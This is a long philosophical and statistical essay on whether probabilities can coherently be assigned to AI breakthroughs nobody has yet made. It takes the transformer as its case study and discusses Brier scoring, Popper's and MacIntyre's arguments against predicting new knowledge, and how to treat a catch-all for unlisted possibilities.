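# Can forecasters assign coherent probabilities to AI breakthroughs that have not been made?

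## What it means to forecast an idea nobody has had

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. Here, a breakthrough is a new method or idea that makes something possible for the first time, or much cheaper than before. Researchers assign probabilities to breakthroughs in surveys, traders do so on prediction markets, and modellers build these probabilities into estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Breakthroughs are unusually difficult to forecast because an exact description of a new idea already contains much of the idea, whereas describing next year's election result does nothing to bring it about.

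Suppose someone had asked a forecaster in late 2016 about what became the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer represents each word of a text as a list of numbers and revises each list by taking a weighted average of the other words' lists, with weights it computes from the text. In training it processes all the words at once, whereas the leading networks of 2016 processed a sentence one word at a time.

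*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a method for machine translation. The system to beat was Google's own GNMT, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues had described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* in September 2016. GNMT was a recurrent network, which carried a running memory from each word to the next.

### Three ways to write the question

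Our forecaster's question could take three forms.

- By effect, naming what the breakthrough would achieve: before the end of 2017, will someone publish a single network that scores at least 26 BLEU on the 2014 English–German test, using at most a fifth of GNMT's training computation? (BLEU measures how closely a machine's translations match human ones, on a scale up to 100.)
- By problem, naming the stated question that the breakthrough would settle: before the end of 2017, will someone publish a network that can process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training and still match GNMT's score on that test?
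- By construction, naming how the breakthrough works in enough detail to build it: will a network with the following design reach that score? The design itself then follows.

Anyone who followed the field could have asked the question by effect in 2016, because the test was public and Wu and colleagues had listed slow training among the inherent weaknesses of neural translation. The answer turned out to be yes. In Vaswani and colleagues' comparison, GNMT scored 24.6 after 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations in training, and the smaller of their two transformers scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10^18, about a seventh as many.

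Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. One was translating about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual person, for which the median answer was eight years. The milestone specified a level of performance but not a method for reaching it.

A forecaster could also have defined the question by the problem to be solved, because that problem was already described in print. In *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016) criticized recurrent networks because each step has to wait for the previous step's output, which limits parallel computation. Google's engineers had already designed GNMT around the same limitation. They let only the bottom layer read the sentence in both directions, because doing so in every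 layer would have left most of their processors idle.

Several groups had already found answers other than the transformer by then. Bradbury and colleagues relied largely on convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbours and can run everywhere in the sentence at once. So did *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (2016), which introduced a network called ByteNet. Another convolutional network, ConvS2S, scored 25.16 BLEU on the English–German test before the transformer appeared, enough to resolve the question by problem as yes. It failed both conditions of the question by effect, but it would have met a slightly looser version (25 BLEU at half of GNMT's computation). A good forecast on either question was therefore about a whole class of possible inventions, and a forecaster could make one without having thought of the transformer, which was one member of that class.

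The question by construction is another matter. To ask it, the forecaster would have had to write down something like this. From each word's list of numbers, the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query with every word's key to get a score for each pair, divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, d_k, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function). The word's new list is the average of all the values under those weights. For all the words together:

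Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Each layer runs eight of these operations in parallel and passes the result through an ordinary feed-forward network. Six of these layers process the source sentence, and six slightly more elaborate ones produce the translation. Sine and cosine waves added to the input encode word order.

Anyone who could have written that paragraph in 2016 would already have had the design for the transformer. They could also have tested it, since the smaller model took twelve hours to train on eight graphics processors. Their uncertainty would have been about whether the design worked, and it makes sense to assign a probability to that. A forecaster without the design could not have asked whether it would work. The philosopher Karl Popper based his argument against predicting future knowledge on a similar limit.

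These descriptions overlap in practice because ideas develop in stages. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presented a network that used attention, the weighted averaging described above, without any recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An optional extra step applied attention within a single sentence and raised accuracy from 86.3% to 86.8%. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author, later proposed the replacement of recurrent networks that led to the transformer. A close reader in 2016 could have asked whether attention alone would be enough for translation, a question more specific than a statement of the problem but much less specific than a working design.

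Such a reader might well have bet against it. *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* (Kaiser and Bengio, October 2016) tested a convolutional mechanism that updates a network's whole memory in parallel. It scored 29.6 BLEU on English–French translation, compared with 26.4 for an attention-based network of similar size. The following year, Kaiser co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others.

### From a question to a score

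A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to a statement that will turn out true or false. If the statement is unclear, so is the forecast, so forecasters write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. Small gaps in these rules can change the outcome. Suppose the question by effect had required "three points more than GNMT". Wu and colleagues gave 24.17 as the English–German score of their single model, while Vaswani and colleagues used 24.6, the figure for a version with extra tuning. The smaller transformer's score of 27.3 is high enough if GNMT's score is 24.17, but not if it is 24.6. The survey's translation milestone is even less precise, since it requires adequate quality on "most types of text" and doesn't specify a test or judge.

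A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 1, and an event can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. If our forecaster gives 20% to a convolutional network being first to meet the target and 15% to a recurrent one, the chance that some design meets it must be at least 35%. It is harder to decide how much to add for designs the forecaster hasn't thought of, because the rules don't determine that amount.

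Real forecasts break these rules. Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked a smaller group when machines could do the same for every occupation. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks of every occupation, so occupations should not take longer to automate. Yet the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 45 years for all tasks and after 122 years for all occupations. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but it is hard to see how both group answers could be right. Answers also differed depending on whether respondents gave a year for a fixed probability or a probability for a fixed year, though the two requests are logically equivalent.

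A forecaster is calibrated if about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can't be judged from a single event, and even twenty forecasts provide little evidence. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated breakthroughs a 10% chance, two should happen on average, but four or more will happen about 13% of the time. Major breakthroughs are rare, so a forecaster's record on them builds up slowly.

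The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 20% to the question by effect would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, well above the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

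Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q, so reporting q gives the lowest expected score. The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster separates successes from failures, which calibration does not measure. If a tenth of all proposed methods succeed, a forecaster who gives every one of them 10% is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell them apart. A forecaster who gives high probabilities to the successes and low ones to the failures gets a better Brier score.

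### Ideas and computing power

Some progress in AI doesn't require a new idea. Vaswani and colleagues trained a larger transformer with the same design and about seven times the computation, which raised the translation score from 27.3 to 28.4. The larger transformer also beat GNMT by 3.8 points with the same amount of training computation, and that gain came from better methods. Forecasters can extrapolate gains from scale with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power. A developer can also plan and buy such gains, but nobody can plan and buy a new idea in the same way.

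The line between the two is disputed, because the value of an idea can depend on the computing power behind it. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and older, recurrent networks of similarly small size, and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same error. The recurrent networks needed 7.9 times as much as the transformers at a lenient error target and 29 times as much at a stricter one. The researchers estimate a ratio of about 77 at the computing budgets usual in 2017. A question that defines a breakthrough by its effect, such as "a method that cuts training compute tenfold", would therefore resolve no at the lenient target and yes at the stricter one for the same invention, so its resolution criteria would have to specify the scale.

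The same study suggests that much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from using a few old ideas on larger computers. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could trace less than a factor of 100 to improvements that work at small scale. In their reconstruction, two changes make up 88% of the gain at 2023 levels of computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both help more as computing power grows. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar view after sorting advances by whether they depend on computing power and finding that the most important ones mostly do.

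That conclusion is less certain than it looks from the numbers. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the recurrent networks in the experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend up to 10^23. Ho also suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. People who build AI systems also have views about which kind of progress comes next. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and argued that the field now needs fundamental research again, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Sutskever later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

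### Three senses of "meaningful"

People who say it is meaningless to assign a probability to an unmade breakthrough may have quite different objections, and the example of the transformer helps distinguish them.

In 2016, people could have stated the event in terms of its effect or the problem it solved, but only someone who already had the construction could have stated that. Whether an event can be stated depends on what it takes to describe an idea, so a forecaster's track record doesn't help answer the question.

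Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. A forecaster can describe an event clearly and still give it a probability that conflicts with their other probabilities, as happened in the survey's answers about tasks and occupations. Coherence is harder when the forecaster has to leave room for possibilities they cannot list.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Someone who in 2016 gave 1% to the question defined by effect, and 99% to its failure, would have been coherent but earned a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible. Grace and colleagues thought that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress over longer periods has been "impressively regular" in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy. If they are right, forecasts of broad effects should be more accurate than forecasts of particular ideas. Checking this requires a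 record of forecasts whose outcomes are known.

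## The argument that stating an invention is already making it

Some philosophers hold that nobody can predict a new idea, because the prediction would have to contain the idea. Karl Popper made this argument central to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. Popper called this belief historicism and saw Karl Marx as one of its chief proponents.

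### Popper's five steps

Popper condensed the argument in the book's preface, and McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through it line by line:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
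4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists have set themselves an impossible aim.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper supported this step by arguing that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. Anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of how the internet would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

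McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food. The example shows that a forecast can fail when it leaves out new knowledge, but not that forecasters have to leave it out. Malthus could have allowed for some improvement in farming without knowing what it would be.

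Popper admitted that this short argument was not a logical proof. He said he had one, and published it much later in *The Open Universe* (1982). The proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To predict a result exactly, a predictor must first do the work needed to reach it, so the prediction comes no earlier than the result. Popper applied the same reasoning to a society of predictors that exchange results, so pooling everyone's knowledge would not help.

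This argument restricts exact predictions much more than rough ones. Someone multiplying 4,817 by 6,233 does not know that the answer is 30,024,361 until they have worked it out. But before they do, they can see almost at once that it lies between 29.76 million (4,800 × 6,200) and 30.87 million (4,900 × 6,300).

Popper's target was the prediction of history insofar as new knowledge might influence it. He thought some social prediction was still possible. Economists, for instance, could predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. Some admirers read him more broadly. The commentator Samuel Brittan wrote in 2005 that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". In *Flogging a Straw Man*, Taylor finds the argument unassailable against anyone who claims to know the exact future state of a society, but thinks history might still have broad patterns, like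 the stages in the life of an organism.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops, aghast to realize that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the speaker has just invented it.

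MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention includes saying what it is. If the invention is a radically new concept, the forecaster must already have that concept, so it is no longer a future invention. MacIntyre concludes that the notion of predicting radical conceptual innovation is incoherent. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* applies the same reasoning to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Anyone who predicted in 1901 that someone would formulate the theory would have needed its equations to specify what they were predicting.

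In both cases the forecaster describes the breakthrough by how it works. The Stone Age forecaster could instead have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four people. The listener could have understood that prediction, argued about it and checked it later without the concept of a wheel. The wheel example makes describing how the invention works look unavoidable because a wheel is so simple that saying what it is comes very close to saying how to make one.

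General relativity could also have been described in 1901 by the problem it would solve. Astronomers knew that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was shifting by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A forecaster could have asked whether, by 1920, someone would publish a theory of gravity that accounted for the excess without unseen matter and without a constant chosen to fit. The last condition rules out the astronomer Asaph Hall's 1894 solution, which matched Mercury's orbit by slightly altering the exponent in Newton's law. Einstein met both conditions in November 1915 using concepts that nobody had in 1901, so a forecaster could have correctly answered yes without any idea of curved spacetime.

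MacIntyre accepts elsewhere in the same chapter that a prediction can be possible under one description and impossible under another. He imagines a chess player whose identical twin always makes the same moves in the same endgames. The player is deciding whether to move his knight or his bishop when someone mentions that the twin faced this position yesterday. The player can now predict "I will make the same move as my brother" but not "I will move the knight". MacIntyre uses the case to refine a claim about decisions and doesn't apply it to inventions, but it seems to fit them well. "Someone will find a way to move heavy loads" identifies a future idea without giving its content, much as "the same move as my brother" identifies a move without saying which piece will be moved.

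The same distinction separates "someone will find a cure" from "the cure will be this molecule". Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, is pessimistic about foreseeing science but sees no inherent problem in predicting that someone will make a certain discovery. In Rescher's view, nobody can know beforehand what the discovery will consist of. A forecaster can therefore assign a 30% probability to a cure for some disease by 2040 without having a candidate molecule in mind.

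### Ideas that are partly worked out

Real ideas often specify more than a bare effect but less than a full design. MacIntyre considers the objection that Jules Verne predicted aircraft and submarines. He replies that anybody who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine is new but not *radically* new. He also replies that Verne merely foretold these inventions, as the legendary English prophetess Mother Shipton supposedly did, whereas MacIntyre's argument concerns predictions with rational grounds.

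The reply about birds and machines narrows the argument considerably. If combining familiar concepts doesn't count as radical innovation, the argument doesn't apply to many inventions. The transformer may well be one of them, since its designers combined parts that researchers already used. MacIntyre gives no test for when a combination becomes radical, and a determined critic could describe even the wheel as a combination of a rolling log and a flat disc.

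His point about Verne raises the separate question of whether the forecaster has any evidence, which an argument about what it takes to state an invention can't settle. MacIntyre himself says that scholars, starting with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, have explained how often certain types of discovery occur in particular periods. If these explanations are sound, a forecaster could use them to estimate a rate of discovery without knowing what the discoveries would be.

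Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions another half-specified idea, television. Some people predicted it at the start of the twentieth century, when they knew what the device would do but not how to build it. A forecaster could assign a probability that someone would work out how to make one by a certain date, and could keep doing so as engineers solved more of the design.

Each added detail makes such a forecast more informative but less likely to be right. Rescher illustrates the trade-off with a tree that looks about 25 feet tall. An observer can be quite sure its height is within 5 feet of that figure, and virtually certain it is within 10. Similarly, "someone will transmit moving pictures" is at least as likely as "someone will transmit moving pictures with a spinning disc".

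### Other people's discoveries

Popper's claim in *The Open Universe* is about a predictor's own future results. Predicting someone else's results is easier if the forecaster already knows them. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method now called RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found independently in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. In 1974 a colleague of Cocks could have described the method completely and still given a probability that outsiders would discover it within five years.

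So MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker gave up predicting too soon. People in the next valley could still invent the wheel, and the speaker was well placed to estimate how long they would take. But the speaker could no longer predict the *first* invention of the wheel by anybody. Popper's extension to whole societies applies to that first invention, since nobody outside the society already holds the idea.

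The exception is of limited use to most forecasters, who ask when anyone will make a breakthrough and have no secret design to compare with. It matters more inside a company or laboratory that keeps its methods secret. Someone there may be able to describe a rival's future discovery by its construction when forecasting it, while outsiders can describe it only by its effect or the problem it would solve.

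### Does a probability escape the argument?

MacIntyre's argument applies to modest probabilities as much as to confident predictions. On this argument, a forecaster who cannot say what a wheel is has nothing to assign a probability to, whether the figure is 10% or 100%.

A second version of the argument does depend on confidence. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* sets it out alongside MacIntyre's and compares it with a similar argument that Maurice Finocchiaro made in 1973. Suppose that a theory T implies a discovery D, and scientists already have all the concepts needed to describe D. According to this argument, if they don't yet believe D, they lack sufficient justification for T, so they can't use T to predict D. Once somebody has discovered D, it may justify T, but by then it is too late to predict D.

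This is plausible only if a forecaster must either accept a theory or set it aside. Probabilities allow for partial belief. If T implies D, coherence requires only that

P(D) ≥ P(T)

Suppose a forecaster gives T a 30% chance of being true and D a 50% chance, because D might also happen if T is false. The forecast of D is then perfectly usable. If D does happen, Bayes' rule raises the probability of T to

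P(T | D) = P(T) / P(D) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%

The theory gave some support to the forecast beforehand, and the discovery gave some support to the theory afterwards. Nothing about this is circular.

Part of Popper's thought carries over to probabilities. Coherent forecasters can expect to change their minds, but they can't expect the change to raise or lower their forecast on average. Suppose someone gives a breakthrough a 20% chance this year and is waiting for the result of an experiment. They think there is a 25% chance of an encouraging result, which would raise their forecast to 50%, and a 75% chance of a discouraging one, which would lower it to 10%. The average of the two later forecasts is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, the same as the present forecast. If the average were higher, they would already have reason to raise the forecast. They can't know which later forecast they will hold,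 but they can still have a definite forecast now.

That calculation works only for possibilities that the forecaster has thought of. *Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* (Virmajoki, 2022) uses cases from the philosophy of science to argue that people's ability to conceive of alternatives is deeply limited. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "something other than the possibilities I have listed", but needs some basis for deciding how much. MacIntyre comes close to this question when he mentions, but sets aside, Machiavelli's belief that one might measure how much fortune influences human affairs.

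MacIntyre has a separate argument about mathematics. He imagines a computer program that uses the current state of the field, its history and the talents of living mathematicians to identify some unproved statements that will be proved within ten years. He thinks such a program would need a mechanical procedure for telling provable statements from the rest, and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists for arithmetic. But Church's theorem rules out a procedure that sorts *every* statement correctly. MacIntyre's program has to identify only some, and a program that gives probabilities can be wrong about a few of those.

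His historical example is open to a similar objection. MacIntyre says that nobody could have rationally predicted Alan Turing's proof of the theorem behind much of modern computing. But David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published the underlying problem in 1928, asking whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is valid. A forecaster in 1930 could have given a probability to someone settling it within ten years. Church and Turing both showed in 1936, by different routes, that no such procedure exists. The forecaster would not have needed Turing's new concept, an imaginary computing machine, to give that probability.

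### How much follows from logic alone

Popper said his conclusion rested on strictly logical reasons. Mises Wire objects that he has simply defined "future knowledge" as knowledge that people will have later but don't have now. By that definition nobody has any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Mises Wire compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but a student might still know every answer.

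Popper has a partial defence because his claim is conditional. If knowledge grows, he says, we can't have tomorrow's knowledge today, which is hard to deny. The claim that knowledge will in fact grow in surprising ways needs separate support, most obviously from the historical record. Mises Wire accepts that the record is full of knowledge nobody anticipated and expects more of it. That is a reasonable forecast about future discoveries, based on experience.

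*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* objects that Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments both assume science will change fairly radically. If science is as unpredictable as they think, nobody can be certain that it will. The paper adds that people can know useful things about future research without knowing its results. For example, governments pay for fusion experiments without being able to predict whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but they have good reason to expect that the experiments will help answer that question.

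MacIntyre anticipated a version of this worry. If radical innovation is unpredictable, then for all anyone knows, some genius will invent a way to predict it next year. He replies that philosophers have very few valid proofs of logical impossibility, perhaps none, so critics should not treat his argument as one. This is a fair defence of the chapter as a whole, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement that the notion of predicting radical innovation is incoherent, which sounds like a claim of impossibility.

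Academic philosophers have also disputed whether Popper's reasoning is valid. Peter Urbach raised the doubt in the title of a 1978 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, "Is any of Popper's arguments against historicism valid?" *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz 2004) cites Urbach's paper, reconstructs the argument from the growth of knowledge and defends it against some of its critics, but also maintains that the argument is itself based on a weak form of historicism. That view is understandable, because Popper's first step is a generalization about what drives history, and his conclusion about the future holds only if that generalization continues to be true.

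Even after these objections, forecasters face a limit when an invention is described by its construction, because nobody can give a probability to a particular design until someone has thought of it. Rescher's discussion suggests that the limit also applies to some inventions described by the problem they solve, because new concepts bring new questions. The scientists of antiquity, for example, did not know the half-life of californium and could not have understood the question.

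Not every failure of foresight comes from this limit. Rescher reports that the physicist Robert Millikan thought it highly improbable that any appreciable amount of subatomic energy was available to tap, even though the chemist Frederick Soddy had already speculated in print about atomic bombs. Millikan understood the possibility but misjudged its probability.

### From "will it be found?" to "will it work?"

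Once somebody has described an idea in full, there is still something to forecast, but the question has changed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a research group will come up with a serious design for some task this year, and a 40% chance that such a design would work. If the group has time to test only one design, its chance of success is

P(success) = P(design found) × P(design works, given that it is found) = 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%

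Now the group writes down a design. The first factor becomes 1, and the forecaster should raise the forecast from 12% to 40% before looking at the details. Reading the design might then, for example, lower the forecast to 5% if there is an obvious flaw, or raise it to 70% if there is a clever answer to a known difficulty. The forecaster had none of this information before anyone had found a design.

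The second question stays open longer when an invention is harder to test. The transformer was quick to train, so its inventors could soon find out whether the design worked for translation. Physicists have had detailed designs for fusion reactors for decades, but they can still only forecast whether any of them will produce electricity at a competitive price. In mathematics, the second question can be answered almost as soon as someone has written out a proof in a formal language, because a computer can check every step.

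A forecaster who asks the second question in public also gives the idea away. McDonough notes a similar problem for Marx, whose published account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists the information they needed to correct them. If someone put an untested AI design on a prediction market, every trader would have to read it to estimate its chances, and any trader with enough computing power could build it.

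## Probability for unlisted possibilities and unproved facts

A forecaster who lists the designs that might reach a translation target must also decide how much probability to leave for designs that nobody has thought of. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony called the proposition "something other than the possibilities I have listed" the catch-all. According to Popper's argument, nobody can describe the ideas inside the catch-all, but the forecaster must still give it a number for the probabilities to add up to 1.

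### Does anything fix the number?

Many philosophers have thought that nobody could justify a probability for the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) collects their objections. Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. Richard Bradley asked in 2017 on what basis anyone could choose a probability for prospects they know nothing about. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn argued in 2016 that scientists can judge a listed theory by its background story, whereas the catch-all has no content beyond the denial of the listed theories.

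The difficulty grows when evidence comes in. Suppose H₁ and H₂ are two listed theories, C is the catch-all and E is a new piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule,

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + P(E | H₂)P(H₂) + P(E | C)P(C)]

To use this formula, scientists need P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if the truth is something nobody has thought of. It is hard to see how they would work that out. They can avoid the problem if they only want to compare the two listed theories, because the long denominator is the same for both and cancels:

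P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Salmon concluded that scientists need not calculate the catch-all's probability. Shimony suggested limiting each investigation to its own "local" range of possibilities.

That advice suits a physicist choosing between two theories, but it doesn't help much with forecasting a breakthrough. Suppose a forecaster thinks three designs have chances in the ratio 3:2:1. With the same ratio, the leading design has a 30% chance if the catch-all has a probability of 40%, but only a 5% chance if the catch-all has a probability of 90%.

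De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. In her main example, someone who has heard of novels and poetry collections but not of short stories receives a wrapped book, so "something else" is a catch-all. If the recipient knows that the giver loves experimental literature, they have good reason to think the book is probably something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories failed, as Henri Poincaré described in 1905, has good reason to doubt that the right theory is among today's candidates.

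She also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between the catch-all and ordinary propositions. The receiver can no more list every novel than every book that is neither a novel nor poetry. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "other" may understand none of the three. Ordinary propositions can be hard to assess too. If the giver talks mostly about experimental literature and has never mentioned novels or poetry, the receiver may find it harder to judge how likely a novel is compared with poetry than to judge how likely something else is.

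Her last argument is that the rules of probability already require a catch-all. Anyone who gives a probability to "novel or poetry" must also give one to "neither", just as anyone who gives 30% to rain must give 70% to no rain. On this view, forecasters have a catch-all whenever their list is incomplete, rather than adding one to prepare for ideas they might have later.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that people can make sense of "everything else" when they have no grasp of the full range of possibilities. They also think it a strong claim that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all, including people who have never suspected that their list is incomplete. However, their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) allows a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect to think of new possibilities later. Anyone who forecasts breakthroughs expects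 new ideas, so both sides accept a catch-all for these forecasters.

Steele and Stefánsson also explain how a decision can reveal someone's attitude to the catch-all. In their example, a policymaker considering a plan to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might prefer to go ahead under every listed outcome, but still refuse because something unforeseen could go badly wrong. If the listed outcomes have a total probability of 0.9 and an average value of +10, and the policymaker expects −100 from the unforeseen ones, the plan's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The refusal makes sense only if the policymaker gives the catch-all a substantial probability or expects it to do great harm.

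De Canson shows that evidence can bear on the catch-all, so a probability for it need not be meaningless. She gives no method for choosing that probability, and the evidence will often be thin.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

When someone considers a possibility they had not thought of before, philosophers call it awareness growth. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 assumes that some network will reach the translation target and asks which kind will do so first. The forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to a convolutional network, 0.2 to a recurrent network with steps that need less computation, 0.1 to a mixture of the two and 0.4 to something else. The forecaster then thinks of a network that uses only attention and gives it 0.15.

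With a catch-all, the forecaster can take the 0.15 out of "something else", which falls to 0.25, and leave the other probabilities unchanged. De Canson recommends treating all awareness growth as splitting a coarse possibility into finer ones.

A forecaster without a catch-all has to divide all the probability among the three listed designs, which start at 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167 in the same 3:2:1 ratio. The new design's 0.15 can come only from these three, which leaves them with 0.85. If their ratio stays the same, the convolutional network falls to 0.85 × 3/6 = 0.425, and the others fall to 0.283 and 0.142.

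| Design | With catch-all, before | With catch-all, after | Without catch-all, before | Without catch-all, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| Recurrent, cheaper steps | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.283 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.142 |
| Attention alone | not listed | 0.15 | not listed | 0.150 |
| Something else | 0.40 | 0.25 | none | none |

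The forecaster without a catch-all started with probabilities that were too high for anyone who suspected the list was incomplete. Each new idea can only lower the total probability of the old ones. Coherent forecasters can't expect their probabilities to move in a particular direction, so a forecaster who foresees this fall should lower the probabilities in advance. The amount they take off is in effect a catch-all.

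Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, makes a similar point with bets, using an argument he credits to Shimony. A forecaster who gives three designs probabilities of 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167 should be willing to pay 50p, 33.3p and 16.7p for three bets, each of which pays £1 if its design wins. The bets cost £1 in total, so the forecaster breaks even if one of the three designs wins, loses £1 if an unlisted design wins, and cannot make a profit.

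### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that, when people become aware of new possibilities, they should keep the ratios between their old probabilities. They called this rule reverse Bayesianism. If P is the old set of probabilities and P⁺ the new one, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

In the example, the ratio stays 3:2:1 with or without a catch-all. The rule extends a cautious principle that Bayesians already apply to ordinary evidence, which is to change only the beliefs that the new information affects.

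The principle fails when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner entering their best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and suspects an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although both were on the list from the start.

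*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives a pair of cases that raise a deeper problem. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must keep their 1:1 ratio, the other tenant gets a probability of zero, which is absurd. A more natural response is to give, say, 0.4 each to the landlord and Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant to 0.6.

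In the second case, you are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. This time heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability for Stonehenge should come only from the lion's 0.5, for example with 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge.

The old probabilities had the same structure in both cases, but the sensible changes differ, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can give the right answer every time. Mahtani attributes the difference to attitudes people already have towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. For instance, another tenant would mildly surprise a first-time visitor but astonish a close friend who had often stayed in the flat.

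Forecasts of breakthroughs can resemble either case. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave 0.5 to a recurrent network and 0.5 to a network that processes all the words in parallel, knowing only one parallel design, the convolutional network. Then they thought of a network that uses only attention, which is also parallel. If they had chosen 0.5 because there was one serious candidate on each side, the second parallel candidate should raise the total for parallel designs, as with the other tenant. If they had chosen it from a general judgement about how well parallel designs suit the available processors, the total should stay at 0.5 and the two parallel designs should share it, as with the coin. The forecaster can tell which applies only by remembering the reasons for the original number.

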